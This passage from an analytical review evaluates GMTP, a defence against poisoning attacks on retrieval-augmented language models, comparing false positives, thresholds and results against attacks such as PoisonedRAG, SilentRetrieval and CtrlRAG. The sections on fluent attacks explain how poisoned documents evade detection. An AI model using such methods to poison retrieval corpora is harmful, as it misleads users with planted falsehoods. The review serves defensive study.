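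TrustRAG stopped the two trigger attacks as well as GMTP did. The attack success rate was never above 1% with TrustRAG or above 2% with GMTP. But accuracy was lower with TrustRAG, at 19% to 29.5%, than with GMTP, at 34.5% to 56%. RobustRAG again had mixed results. In the Phantom test on NQ with Contriever, it lowered the attack success rate only from 99.5% to 90%.

### A test by the makers of a rival defence

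In 2026, Yin and colleagues compared GMTP with their own defence, ProGRank, which re-ranks documents by how unstable their gradients are. They also tested GRADA, a graph-based re-ranker, and RAGuard, which repeatedly leaves out one passage and checks the effect.

Their setup was quite different. They used 100 queries per dataset, gave each query a pool of only 50 legitimate passages plus the poisoned ones, and passed the top five to the language model instead of the top ten. PoisonedRAG had five documents per query, so its documents could fill all five places. They used three newer language models and added a newer retriever, BGE, to Contriever and DPR. GMTP had not been tested before on two of their three attacks, Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG. LIAR-RAG alternates between tuning tokens for the retriever and for the language model. Both attacks' documents contain a copy of the query and injected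 tokens.

Yin and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded. They counted a response as accurate if it contained the correct answer and not the attacker's. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the accuracy under attack, both averaged over the three attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence | HotpotQA | NQ | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912; 0.009 | 0.756; 0.165 | 0.891; 0.081 |
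| GMTP | 0.021; 0.166 | 0.093; 0.280 | 0.069; 0.220 |
| GRADA | 0.081; 0.286 | 0.055; 0.567 | 0.027; 0.426 |
| RAGuard | 0.377; 0.351 | 0.307; 0.406 | 0.385; 0.450 |
| ProGRank | 0.000; 0.390 | 0.000; 0.382 | 0.000; 0.447 |

GMTP stopped most of the attacks, and it handled Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG at least as well as PoisonedRAG. Neither GMTP nor GRADA is clearly better at blocking attacks. GMTP beat GRADA on HotpotQA and did worse on the other two datasets. When Yin and colleagues instead counted an attack as successful if the response contained the attacker's answer and not the correct one, GMTP beat GRADA only on NQ.

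GMTP's accuracy, however, was the lowest of the four defences on every dataset. On HotpotQA, about 2% of its answers followed the attacker and 17% were correct, so roughly 80% were neither. This is probably because GMTP had removed the documents that the language model needed, and the prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it could not find the answer. A filter that removed every document would have a very low attack success rate for the same reason. Some of the 80% may be correct answers in different words, which the string check would miss, but that affects the other defences too.

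The low accuracy in the re-run could be due to the settings, since Yin and colleagues may have used a threshold ten times the default. In Kim and colleagues' own tests with λ at 0.1, accuracy under attack stayed much closer to the accuracy without an attack. The re-run's low accuracy and low attack success rates are therefore both weak evidence of how well GMTP works at its default settings.

Yin and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome. They chose ProGRank's settings on a separate fifth of the queries and do not describe doing the same for GMTP. Their sample sizes also seem to vary. When each outcome is either 0 or 1, the average and standard deviation together determine the number of cases. GMTP's accuracy against LIAR-RAG on HotpotQA, printed as 0.261 ± 0.449, fits six correct answers out of 23, while its PoisonedRAG results fit about 100 queries. Several of ProGRank's accuracy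 figures, such as 0.400 ± 0.516, fit only ten. If the ± values are ordinary standard deviations, ProGRank's lead in accuracy is much less certain than it appears in the table. GMTP's shortfall against GRADA is better supported, because most of those figures seem to come from the same 100 or so queries for both defences.

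## How much legitimate content does it remove?

When there is no attack, GMTP removes about 4% to 5% of the documents it examines, all of them legitimate. Search quality, measured by nDCG@10, fell by 7% to 33% when Kim and colleagues tested GMTP without an attack, so the removed documents must include many of the most useful ones.

### Legitimate text that looks improbable

Any word that is hard to predict from its context, such as a rare name, can lower a document's P-score. *InforMask* (2022), a paper on choosing which words to mask during training, gives an example in which RoBERTa must predict the hidden word after "SpeedWeek is an American television program on". The correct answer, ESPN, was not among its top three predictions. The paper's own model predicted it correctly, but many of its errors on a test of factual knowledge also involved rare names.

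Names can be easy to predict, since an article often repeats them. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) tracked how well small MLMs predicted different kinds of word during training. With one training method, proper nouns were among the easier words, and numbers and verbs were among the harder ones. With another, proper nouns were among the hardest. Exact numbers are hard for any model to predict. If a text says a bridge is 347 metres long, nothing in the sentence makes 347 more likely than 346.

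Ordinary words can also score low if they have many synonyms. Kauf and Ivanova mention "computer" and "laptop", which fit the same sentences, so the model divides the probability between them.

The evidence on technical material comes from perplexity filters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false positives. Perplexity also varies widely in general text. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), legitimate NQ documents had an average perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, so a small share of them must have far higher perplexity than the rest. In *CamoDocs* (2026), the highest log-perplexity among legitimate documents retrieved for HotpotQA was 9.93. If the logarithm is natural, that is a perplexity of about 20,000, or 100 times the cut-off that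 Kim and colleagues used for their perplexity filter.

An MLM's predictions also depend on the language and period of its training text. *Logion* (2023) describes a BERT model for premodern Greek, further trained on the works of one author, Psellus, that predicted a hidden token correctly 84.4% of the time. A BERT model trained on modern English would presumably do far worse on the same text. Logion uses its model to find improbable words in surviving texts, since these may be copyists' errors. A typing or scanning error in a legitimate document could therefore look much like an injected token. *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022) found that BERT-type models were usually less resilient to scanning errors than simpler word-vector models, although German was an exception. However, that study tested models trained on damaged text, not models used to score it.

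GMTP appears to have no published measurements on code, scanned documents or languages other than English. Kim and colleagues tested it on three general English collections and did not break down its false positives by type of text.

### The false-positive rate and the loss in ranking

These are GMTP's false-positive rates without an attack. The second row is for the queries to which Kim and colleagues added the trigger word "iPhone".

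| Queries | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| With "iPhone" added | 4.9% | 4.7% | 3.9% |

The rates under attack are lower, at 2.3% to 4.3%. This is odd, because poisoned documents should not make legitimate ones look more natural. Kim and colleagues may have divided by all the retrieved documents, including the poisoned ones. With DPR on NQ, PoisonedRAG documents took up 773 of the 2,000 places in the results, so a rate of 4.2% would shrink to 4.2% × 1,227/2,000, or 2.6%, the reported figure. The other rates fit less closely. Kim and colleagues do not name the retriever for these rates, but the match suggests it was DPR.

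The next table gives nDCG@10 without an attack. It omits DPR with the original queries because the printed scores without a filter are identical to those for the "iPhone" queries, probably due to a copying error.

| Retriever and queries | Dataset | No filter | Perplexity | GMTP | Change with GMTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, original | NQ | 0.488 | 0.494 | 0.452 | −7% |
| Contriever, original | HotpotQA | 0.604 | 0.602 | 0.519 | −14% |
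| Contriever, original | MS MARCO | 0.515 | 0.505 | 0.386 | −25% |
| Contriever, "iPhone" | NQ | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.402 | −9% |
| Contriever, "iPhone" | HotpotQA | 0.589 | 0.587 | 0.497 | −16% |
| Contriever, "iPhone" | MS MARCO | 0.468 | 0.457 | 0.332 | −29% |
| DPR, "iPhone" | NQ | 0.418 | 0.417 | 0.389 | −7% |
| DPR, "iPhone" | HotpotQA | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.226 | −13% |
| DPR, "iPhone" | MS MARCO | 0.171 | 0.170 | 0.114 | −33% |

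The perplexity filter removes almost no legitimate content at the threshold Kim and colleagues chose. GMTP removes the most legitimate content on MS MARCO in all three groups. Web text may be harder for BERT to predict, since MS MARCO consists of passages from the web, while NQ and HotpotQA consist of Wikipedia text, which was part of BERT's training data.

### Relevant documents seem to suffer most

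A false-positive rate of 4% is hard to reconcile with a 33% fall in nDCG@10 unless GMTP removes relevant documents much more often than other legitimate ones. In the last row of the table, the 200 queries returned 2,000 documents, and GMTP removed 78 of them (3.9%). If it had removed relevant documents at the same rate as the rest, nDCG@10 would have fallen by about 4%, to 0.164, instead of to 0.114.

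The score drops by a total of 200 × 0.057 = 11.4 over all the queries. Removing a relevant document can lower a query's score by at most 1, so at least 12 of the 78 removed documents must have been relevant. The real number is probably higher, because many relevant documents are below rank 1 and removing one of them lowers the score by less than 1. If each relevant document in the results added 0.6 to the score, about what a document at rank 2 would add, the results would have contained 57 relevant documents. GMTP would then have removed 19 of those, or a third, but only 59 of the other 1,943 documents, or 3%.

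The printed rate may exclude relevant documents. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues use "clean" for legitimate documents that lack the information needed to answer the query. If they mean the same here, the two figures don't conflict, but GMTP still removes relevant documents far more often than the others.

One possible reason is that relevant documents match a query through more specific words. For a question about a company's opening hours, the passage with the answer may match mainly through the company's name, which is hard to predict. A passage about opening hours in general would match through common words such as "open" and "hours", which are easier to predict. GMTP masks the words that affect the similarity most, so it would mask the name in the first passage and the common words in the second.

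The average P-scores don't support this explanation, because they are higher for relevant documents than for other legitimate ones. They are much higher on NQ with DPR and the "iPhone" queries (0.30 compared with 0.17), and slightly higher on MS MARCO (0.146 compared with 0.139). But an average doesn't show how many documents have very low scores. If a third of the relevant documents scored 0.01 and the rest scored 0.21, the average would be about 0.14. It would be about the same if only 3% scored 0.01 and the rest scored 0.14. With a threshold of 0.0176, GMTP would remove a third of the relevant documents in the first case and 3% in the second.

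A misprint could explain one odd result, but the pattern is similar with Contriever. Kim and colleagues do not discuss the gap or report a separate false-positive rate for relevant documents.

The choice of MLM also matters. With RoBERTa in place of BERT, nDCG@10 in the last row of the table falls only to 0.152, a loss of 11% instead of 33%. RoBERTa was trained on a larger and more varied set of texts, including web pages, so MS MARCO may be easier for it to predict. Kauf and Ivanova also found that RoBERTa's tokenizer split 25% of the words in a general English corpus into pieces, compared with 8% for BERT's. Because pieces of a word are easy to predict from one another, the extra splitting could raise the scores of rare words in legitimate documents. RoBERTa detected the poisoned documents about as well as BERT, so it looks like the better choice for web text.

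### What this does to the answers

Removing a legitimate document matters less if another document contains the same answer or if the language model can give the answer without retrieval. With Contriever and no attack, GMTP lowered answer accuracy from 71.0% to 59.5% on MS MARCO and from 63.5% to 59.5% on NQ, but accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.5% on HotpotQA. These figures are noisy, since two runs on the "iPhone" queries for MS MARCO, both without an attack or a filter, differed by 6 points. Some of the loss is probably real, because the 11.5-point drop on MS MARCO is larger than that difference and accuracy on MS MARCO and NQ fell in every comparison.

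Yin and colleagues also tested GMTP without an attack, using a different measure of answer quality for each dataset:

| Dataset | Measure | No defence | GMTP | GRADA | RAGuard | ProGRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | F1 (overlap of words with the correct answer) | 0.440 | 0.300 | 0.251 | 0.431 | 0.304 |
| NQ | Exact match | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| MS MARCO | ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.251 | 0.235 | 0.202 |

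In Yin and colleagues' tests, GMTP did clear damage on HotpotQA and almost none on MS MARCO, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found. The different settings may explain this, especially the higher λ that Yin and colleagues list.

The NQ result may also come from very few questions. The score without a defence is 0.175 ± 0.035, which fits two runs that scored 0.15 and 0.20. GMTP's 0.100 ± 0.000 fits two runs that both scored 0.10. If each run had 20 questions, the number of correct answers out of 40 fell from seven without a defence to four with GMTP.

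### Raising λ

The threshold τ is λ times the average P-score of the calibration documents, so doubling λ doubles the threshold. How many more legitimate documents this removes depends on how their scores are spread. Take ten legitimate documents with these invented P-scores, which have the same average as the NQ calibration sample, 0.225:

0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36, 0.46, 0.60

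| λ | τ | Legitimate documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0225 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.0675 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1125 | 4 of 10 |
| 1.0 | 0.225 | 6 of 10 |

A poisoned document with a P-score of 0.0002 would fail at all of these settings. Raising λ above 0.1 gains very little against attacks like those in Kim and colleagues' main tests, because GMTP already catches at least 96.7% of the poisoned documents. A higher λ makes sense only against attacks whose documents score closer to legitimate ones. It also affects every ordinary query, and Kim and colleagues found that retrieval got worse as λ rose.

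On MS MARCO, even the slightly lower threshold from random documents left Contriever's nDCG@10 on the "iPhone" queries 22% below the score without a filter.

Perplexity filters face the same trade-off. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) set the threshold low enough to catch 80% or 90% of the attack texts. The filter then discarded little or no real text when the attacks were HotFlip texts, but about 85% to 90% of the real text in two datasets when the attack texts were more natural. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the threshold is meant to catch.

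Zou and colleagues report that a perplexity filter strict enough to catch most PoisonedRAG documents also flags a very large share of legitimate text, even for the version of the attack with tuned tokens. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that a perplexity filter caught nearly all such documents while flagging almost no legitimate text. Zou and colleagues say they computed perplexity with "cl100k_base", but this is a tokenizer and can't assign probabilities to text on its own, so it is unclear what they measured.

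### When poisoned documents are rare

In some of Kim and colleagues' tests, half of the documents were poisoned. In normal use, most queries would return no poisoned documents, so a larger share of the flagged documents would be legitimate. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 documents, assuming the detector catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned documents caught | Legitimate documents flagged | Precision |
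|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Its precision falls because there are fewer poisoned documents to find, while the number of legitimate ones stays high. If p is the share of poisoned documents, the precision is

0.99p / (0.99p + 0.05(1 − p))

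If 1 in 1,000 documents is poisoned, about 50 of every 51 flagged documents are legitimate. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the assumed rate. A rate that low is also hard to measure, because a test of 2,000 legitimate documents would produce only about two false positives.

False positives are a bigger problem when scanning a whole corpus. A 5% false-positive rate on the 2.6 million documents in NQ would produce about 130,000 false alarms. If the corpus contained 1,000 poisoned documents, the detector would find 990 of them, but they would make up less than 1% of the flagged documents. The published form of GMTP needs a query and can't scan a whole corpus, so this calculation assumes a query-free version with the same error rates.

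A filter that examines only the top ten documents and wrongly removes 5% of legitimate ones would remove half a legitimate document per query on average. If the errors were independent, about 40% of ordinary queries would lose at least one document. Most of the removed documents would be irrelevant to the query, and the next ones in the ranking would replace them, so the harm comes from removing relevant documents.

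False-positive rates of this size are common in related work. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested perplexity filters on prompts instead of documents, and one filter flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. They list Kim and colleagues' paper among the eight that reported one.

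### Thresholds in other collections

Kumar and Sahaym also tested ten defences on four collections: general questions, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. They did not test GMTP, which they describe as the only detector of this kind that they left out even though their hardware could run it. Their results still show that a threshold set on one collection can work poorly on another.

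The first stage of TrustRAG, which uses the same fixed thresholds for every collection, removed 1.4% of legitimate medical documents, about 15% of the general and legal ones, and 66.5% of the financial ones. A defence from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) was much more consistent. It splits each document in two, compares the perplexity of the halves, and sets its thresholds at percentiles of legitimate documents' scores. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated it separately on each collection, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 10%. The actual rates were between 6.5% and 11.5%.

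A filter's detection rate can vary widely between collections even when its false-positive rate stays steady. Kumar and Sahaym's perplexity filter removed at most 0.5% of legitimate documents in every collection, but it missed 6% of the poisoned documents in the medical collection, 55% in the legal one, and all of them in the other two.

The paper's main finding is that a detector can still rank documents well after its threshold has stopped working. The test with padded medical documents illustrates this. The paper's detector had learned to give short documents higher scores, because the poisoned medical documents were much shorter than most legitimate ones. Padding the poisoned documents lowered their scores below the threshold. A version of the detector that did not use document length missed only 2.6% of the padded documents.

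A new threshold can help in a case like this, but only if the detector still separates adversarial documents from legitimate ones. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the medical documents and also deleted the target question from them, their detector ranked the documents no better than chance.

GMTP could have a similar problem with legitimate text. Suppose an operator calibrates it on encyclopedia articles, which gives a threshold of 0.0225, and later adds parts catalogues. If the catalogues have P-scores of about 0.01 and poisoned documents score 0.0002, GMTP still ranks the two correctly but removes every catalogue. Recalibrating on the whole collection would hardly help if catalogues made up only 2% of it, because the average P-score would barely change. A separate threshold for catalogues, perhaps 0.001, would keep them and still catch the poisoned documents.

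An operator can check for this by running the filter on a sample from each source and counting the documents it removes. Kumar and Sahaym recommend reporting both the missed poisoned documents and the false positives at the threshold in use, and comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate. By their standard, a filter that catches every poisoned document but removes more than half of the legitimate ones does not count as a detector.

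### Removing, down-ranking or reviewing

Removal is the most damaging response to a false alarm. If the only relevant document for a query is at rank 1, removing it lowers nDCG@10 from 1 to 0. Moving it to rank 5 would lower the score to 0.39, and a language model that receives the top ten documents could still use it. But a poisoned document at rank 5 would also reach the model.

GRADA and ProGRank re-rank documents instead of removing them. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) report in *GRADA* that it cut attack success by up to 80% on NQ with minimal loss of accuracy. In Yin and colleagues' tests without an attack, however, GRADA lowered F1 on HotpotQA from 0.440 to 0.251, a bigger loss than with GMTP. ProGRank lowered it to 0.304. The language model received only five documents in these tests, so moving a document from rank 2 to rank 6 had the same effect as removing it.

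RAGuard, the defence that leaves out one passage at a time, had almost no effect on answers when there was no attack. It also stopped the fewest attacks of the four defences that Yin and colleagues compared.

Whether to remove a flagged document depends on how likely it is to be poisoned and on the cost of each mistake. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule from decision theory. If keeping a poisoned document is ρ times as costly as removing a legitimate one, the operator should remove a document when its probability of being poisoned is at least

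1 / (1 + ρ)

At ρ = 20, removal makes sense only if a flagged document has more than about a 4.8% chance of being poisoned. In the example with 1 poisoned document in 1,000, that chance is only 1.9%, so the operator should keep the document unless ρ is above about 50. If half of the documents were poisoned, the chance would be 95%, and removal would be right even if the two mistakes were equally harmful. To apply this rule to GMTP, an operator would first have to estimate how common poisoned documents are, because a P-score isn't the probability that a document is poisoned.

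The rule can also include human review as a third option. With ρ = 20 and a 1.94% chance of poisoning, keeping the document has an expected loss of 0.0194 × 20 = 0.39, where 1 is the loss from removing a legitimate document. Removing it has an expected loss of 0.98. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, review is the best choice whenever the loss from reviewing is below 0.39. Kumar and Sahaym describe this option but do not use it in their main comparison.

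A reviewer should find most of GMTP's false alarms easy to recognise, since a list of surnames looks nothing like adversarial text such as "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading". But at one minute each, the 130,000 false alarms from a scan of NQ would take more than 2,100 hours to check. Review is also too slow for a user waiting for an answer, so the system would have to keep or withhold a flagged document in the meantime.

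## What happens when the injected text is fluent?

GMTP looks for words that don't fit their context, so it should have more trouble with poisoned documents that read well. Kim and colleagues tested two ways an attacker can produce such documents: one attack that rewards natural wording during tuning, and versions of their attacks that inject fewer tokens. An attacker can also write a plausible falsehood without any tuning, or take replacement words from an MLM, but they did not test GMTP on either.

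### Why GMTP caught Adversarial Decoding

*Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) uses a language model to write each document one token at a time. At every step, it keeps the continuations that score best on similarity to the target queries and on readability. It computes the readability score by asking a language model whether the text is readable and comparing how strongly the model favors "yes" and "no".

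The researchers added this score because text can have low perplexity and still be gibberish, as with an earlier attack called BEAST. To show the difference, they set two filters to catch 80% of each attack's RAG documents and measured the share of legitimate MS MARCO documents that each filter discarded.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | GPT-4o readability filter |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 13.3% | 0.0% |
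| Adversarial Decoding | 16.7% | 63.3% |

Tuning for readability made the readability filter useless but hardly changed the result for the perplexity filter. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 30 legitimate documents, so the small difference in the perplexity column means little.

GMTP still caught nearly all of the Adversarial Decoding documents in tests by Kim and colleagues. These documents had higher masked-token probabilities than HotFlip documents, but most had P-scores below 0.001, about a hundredth of the average for legitimate documents. Kim and colleagues suggest that the need for high similarity still forces some unlikely tokens into the text.

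One of the examples printed by Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov contains the sentence "iPhone was created by Steven Spielberg". It is grammatical, but if "iPhone" is masked, an MLM may well predict a film title instead. A reader could call the whole text readable despite a few such words, whereas GMTP scores the document by its five least predictable selected tokens. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov also capped the readability score at a low value, so once texts were readable enough, only similarity decided between them. Their language model chose each token before the later ones were written, while an MLM can also use the words that come after a masked token.

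The hypothesis is plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not test it directly. A direct test would require varying how much the attack rewards naturalness and measuring the masked-token probabilities at each setting.

### Newer attacks with near-normal perplexity

Three later attacks produce text with much lower perplexity than HotFlip's. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li and Lupart, 2025) describes an attack that tunes a document's vectors instead of its words. The attack looks for vectors that stay close to those of a real document but correspond to different words, and a second model turns them back into text. The attacker doesn't need to know any queries.

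Nothing in this method rewards fluency, and the text is nonsense, but the text's average perplexity was between 159 and 522 on six datasets, compared with about 6,000 to 59,000 for HotFlip. Li and Lupart think this is because the second model predicts each token from vectors that reflect the whole document. They plotted the perplexities for one dataset, a collection of Quora questions, and found that a filter would have difficulty separating their documents from the originals, but they give no detection rate.

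*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to write fluent poisoned text of at most 40 tokens. The training rewards text that retrievers rank highly, that changes the answer, that still works when the user rephrases the question, and that has low perplexity. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the poisoned text had an average perplexity of 13.1, lower than the 23.4 for the dataset itself.

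The low figure is partly due to repetition. In a printed example about who has the ball in a game of Quidditch, a text of about 20 words names the ball twice and the team three times. Repeated names are easy to predict from one another, for both an MLM and a left-to-right model. These names are probably also the words that matter most for similarity, so I expect GMTP to miss many Confundo documents.

 

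*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) starts from the passage that already ranks first for the target question. The attack tunes some of the passage's tokens, then uses a language model to add a sentence with the false claim. The tuning rewards similarity and penalises any GPT-2 perplexity above 50. With one document per question, the top-10 hit rate was 84.6% on a 361,000-passage part of the NQ corpus and 81.3% on all of MS MARCO. On NQ, the adversarial passages had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for legitimate passages.

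Qian also tested four detectors on documents from four attacks and measured how many each detector caught. GASLITE documents have a perplexity of only 38.6 in this test because this version of the attack also limits perplexity.

| Detector | Zhong and colleagues' HotFlip attack | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
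| GPT-4 as a filter | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Detector trained on the HotFlip passages | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| Test for unusual document vectors | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

On NQ, 95% of legitimate passages have a perplexity below 48.6, so the perplexity filter would wrongly flag nearly 5% of them. It catches 8.7% of the poisoned documents, which is hardly better than its false-positive rate. The paper gives no false-positive rates for the other three detectors, so it is hard to know whether even a 34.2% detection rate is useful.

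Human readers did slightly better. Ten annotators rated 600 documents and flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval documents as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of legitimate documents and 83.3% of HotFlip documents. The difference between SilentRetrieval and legitimate documents could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064), but the annotators also rated SilentRetrieval documents less fluent, at 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.52 for legitimate ones.

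None of these three papers reports masked-token probabilities. A limit on average perplexity still allows some unlikely words. In a 100-token document with a perplexity of 28.4, replacing two tokens with ones to which GPT-2 gives a probability of 0.0001 would raise the perplexity to about 32. Replacing nine would raise it to about 48, still under the limit. GMTP works best with at least five injected tokens, so a typical SilentRetrieval document might contain too few. This estimate is rough because BERT could give the same tokens quite different probabilities.

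### One injected token instead of thirty

Kim and colleagues also gave the attacker fewer tokens to inject, to look for cases where GMTP fails. The table shows the results for PoisonedRAG with DPR. Each cell gives the number of the attack's 1,000 documents that the retriever returned, the share that GMTP removed, and the approximate number left.

| Injected tokens | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
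| 1 | 282; 50.4%; 140 | 396; 70.2%; 118 | 177; 57.1%; 76 |
| 5 | 571; 96.3%; 21 | 781; 99.2%; 6 | 535; 98.5%; 8 |
| 10 | 678; 99.9%; 1 | 833; 99.8%; 2 | 693; 99.9%; 1 |
| 30 | 773; 100%; 0 | 903; 99.9%; 1 | 773; 99.9%; 1 |

With one token instead of 30, the retriever returned 56% to 77% fewer poisoned documents, which Kim and colleagues present as the tradeoff for stealth. But the number that reached the language model, which is what the attacker cares about, rose from at most one to between 76 and 140. The one-token attack was therefore the most successful version against a system with GMTP, even though it got the fewest documents retrieved. With five tokens, GMTP already removed almost all the poisoned documents.

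Attacks on a trigger word don't work well with only a few injected tokens. Phantom and Adversarial Decoding documents never appeared in the retrieval results with one injected token, and they appeared at most four times per dataset with five. PoisonedRAG still works because its false passages are already on the right subject.

GMTP removed as many as half of the one-token documents, which is surprising because, with the usual threshold for NQ, it removes such a document only if the other four tokens in the P-score have an average probability below about 0.03. Kim and colleagues conclude that GMTP can detect even a single unnatural token. But the false passages may be hard to predict even without the injected token, perhaps because they are short and give the MLM little context. The one about school uniforms has only eight words as printed. Running the test with no injected tokens would show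 which explanation is right and how GMTP handles ordinary falsehoods.

### False passages with no tuned tokens

In the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker puts the target question, instead of tuned tokens, in front of a false passage written by a language model.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared this black-box version of the attack with the white-box version, which tunes tokens for similarity. Their success rates differed by no more than three percentage points on all five standard datasets. On NQ, the rates were 62% for black-box and 64% for white-box. Tuning tokens seems to add almost nothing to the success rate when the attacker knows the question.

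The quality of the false passage matters more. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini to write the passages, the black-box success rate on NQ rose from 62% to 84%. This kind of attack therefore gets stronger as language models improve.

In the benchmark, which covers 13 attacks and seven defences, detection-based defences had a negligible effect on most attacks. On NQ, neither a perplexity filter nor a vector-length filter lowered any attack's success rate by more than two percentage points. The perplexity filter lowered the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 62% to 60%. This agrees with Kumar and Sahaym's test, in which a perplexity filter missed all of the black-box PoisonedRAG documents on NQ.

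The benchmark does not include GMTP, so its verdict doesn't apply to GMTP directly. The benchmark's perplexity filter also did nothing against white-box PoisonedRAG, although Kim and colleagues' filter caught nearly all of their white-box documents. This may be because Zhang, Xin and colleagues used the attack's released code, which starts tuning from the question instead of from mask tokens. The two filters may also have had different thresholds.

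Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may struggle with untuned false or biased text, and say they did not test this case. If a document contains a copy of the question, GMTP would probably select the question's main words, such as "CEO" and "OpenAI". The false passage is likely to repeat those words, which makes them easy to predict. In Yin and colleagues' tests, GMTP stopped attacks whose documents contained a copy of the query, but those documents also had injected tokens.

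Kim and colleagues defend their method by arguing that an attacker who doesn't tune a document can't be sure the retriever will return it. This is a fair point about a false news article written with no particular question in mind, but it is much weaker when the attacker can copy the question. In the benchmark, black-box PoisonedRAG documents filled nearly all of the top five places on NQ.

Copying the target question into the injected text has limits. Hu and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG and three other attacks became 40% to 50% less successful when users rephrased the question. Competition from accurate documents also weakens the attack. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added five correct passages per question to the NQ corpus, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%, and with 30 correct passages it fell to 3%. But each added passage also began with the target question,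 so ordinary accurate documents would probably compete less well.

### Replacement words from a masked language model

An attacker can also use an MLM to choose the words. *CtrlRAG* (Sui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a false document the system already retrieves. The attack replaces words that don't help the ranking with words an MLM such as BERT suggests for the same positions, and keeps the version that ranks highest. The attacker only needs to see which documents the system cites.

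Replacing words with an MLM's suggestions should make an attack harder for GMTP to detect, because GMTP uses BERT to find words that BERT would not have predicted. Each replacement comes from the top of the MLM's list, so its masked-token probability should be fairly high. Several replacements may fit badly together, because the MLM suggests each one with the original neighbours in place. But they are unlikely to look as odd as "dade approved sweaters".

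The 2026 paper is an extended abstract without measurements. *CtrlRAG* (Sui and Tang, 2025), an earlier paper on the same attack, reports success rates of up to 90% on commercial language models, with five documents per question in MS MARCO. If GMTP fails against these documents, it would be because they lack the kind of sign it is designed to detect, so changing the threshold would not help much.

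### How much retrieval strength fluency costs

An attacker who has to use natural wording has fewer words to choose from. In the ferry example, the natural replacement "port" raised similarity to the query far less than "sweaters" did. The attacker would therefore need many more natural words, or a document that is already close to the query.

In some tests, fluent documents were retrieved much less often than less fluent ones. In Kim and colleagues' tests on NQ with Contriever, Adversarial Decoding documents appeared in the results only about a fifth as often as Phantom documents. Not all of this difference is due to fluency, since Phantom also uses the retriever's gradients and Adversarial Decoding doesn't. In Li and Lupart's tests, their documents reached the top ten for 49% of NQ queries, compared with 77% for HotFlip's. HotFlip's documents reached the top ten more often on all six datasets,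 but Li and Lupart's reached the top 50 more often on four of them.

Other measurements show a low cost or none. Qian varied the limit on perplexity:

| Perplexity limit | Average perplexity | Top-10 hit rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% | 49.2% |

About three quarters of the poisoned documents still reached the top ten under the strictest limit, which made them less surprising than the average legitimate passage. Fluency even seemed to help Confundo. When Hu and colleagues removed the reward for low perplexity, the share of poisoned texts retrieved fell from 100% to 93%, and average perplexity rose from 13 to 64. They don't explain why retrieval got worse.

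The results are easier to reconcile if fluency reduces an attack's success more when a document has to match more queries. SilentRetrieval and Confundo generate a separate text for each question. Each text is on the question's subject, so its natural wording already includes many words that raise its similarity to the question. Adversarial Decoding, as Kim and colleagues used it, has to make a refusal command match every query that mentions an iPhone. Qian's results support this explanation. The hit rate fell from 76.3% when one document had to match two related queries to 58.4% when it had to match five.

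Fluent documents also work better on retrievers they weren't tuned for. Qian tuned documents for Contriever and tested them on five other systems, where the top-10 hit rate was between 57% and 73%. HotFlip passages rarely transfer this well. The difference suggests that a fluent document's ranking depends more on its meaning and less on odd tokens, so GMTP has less to detect.

### Attackers who know about the filter

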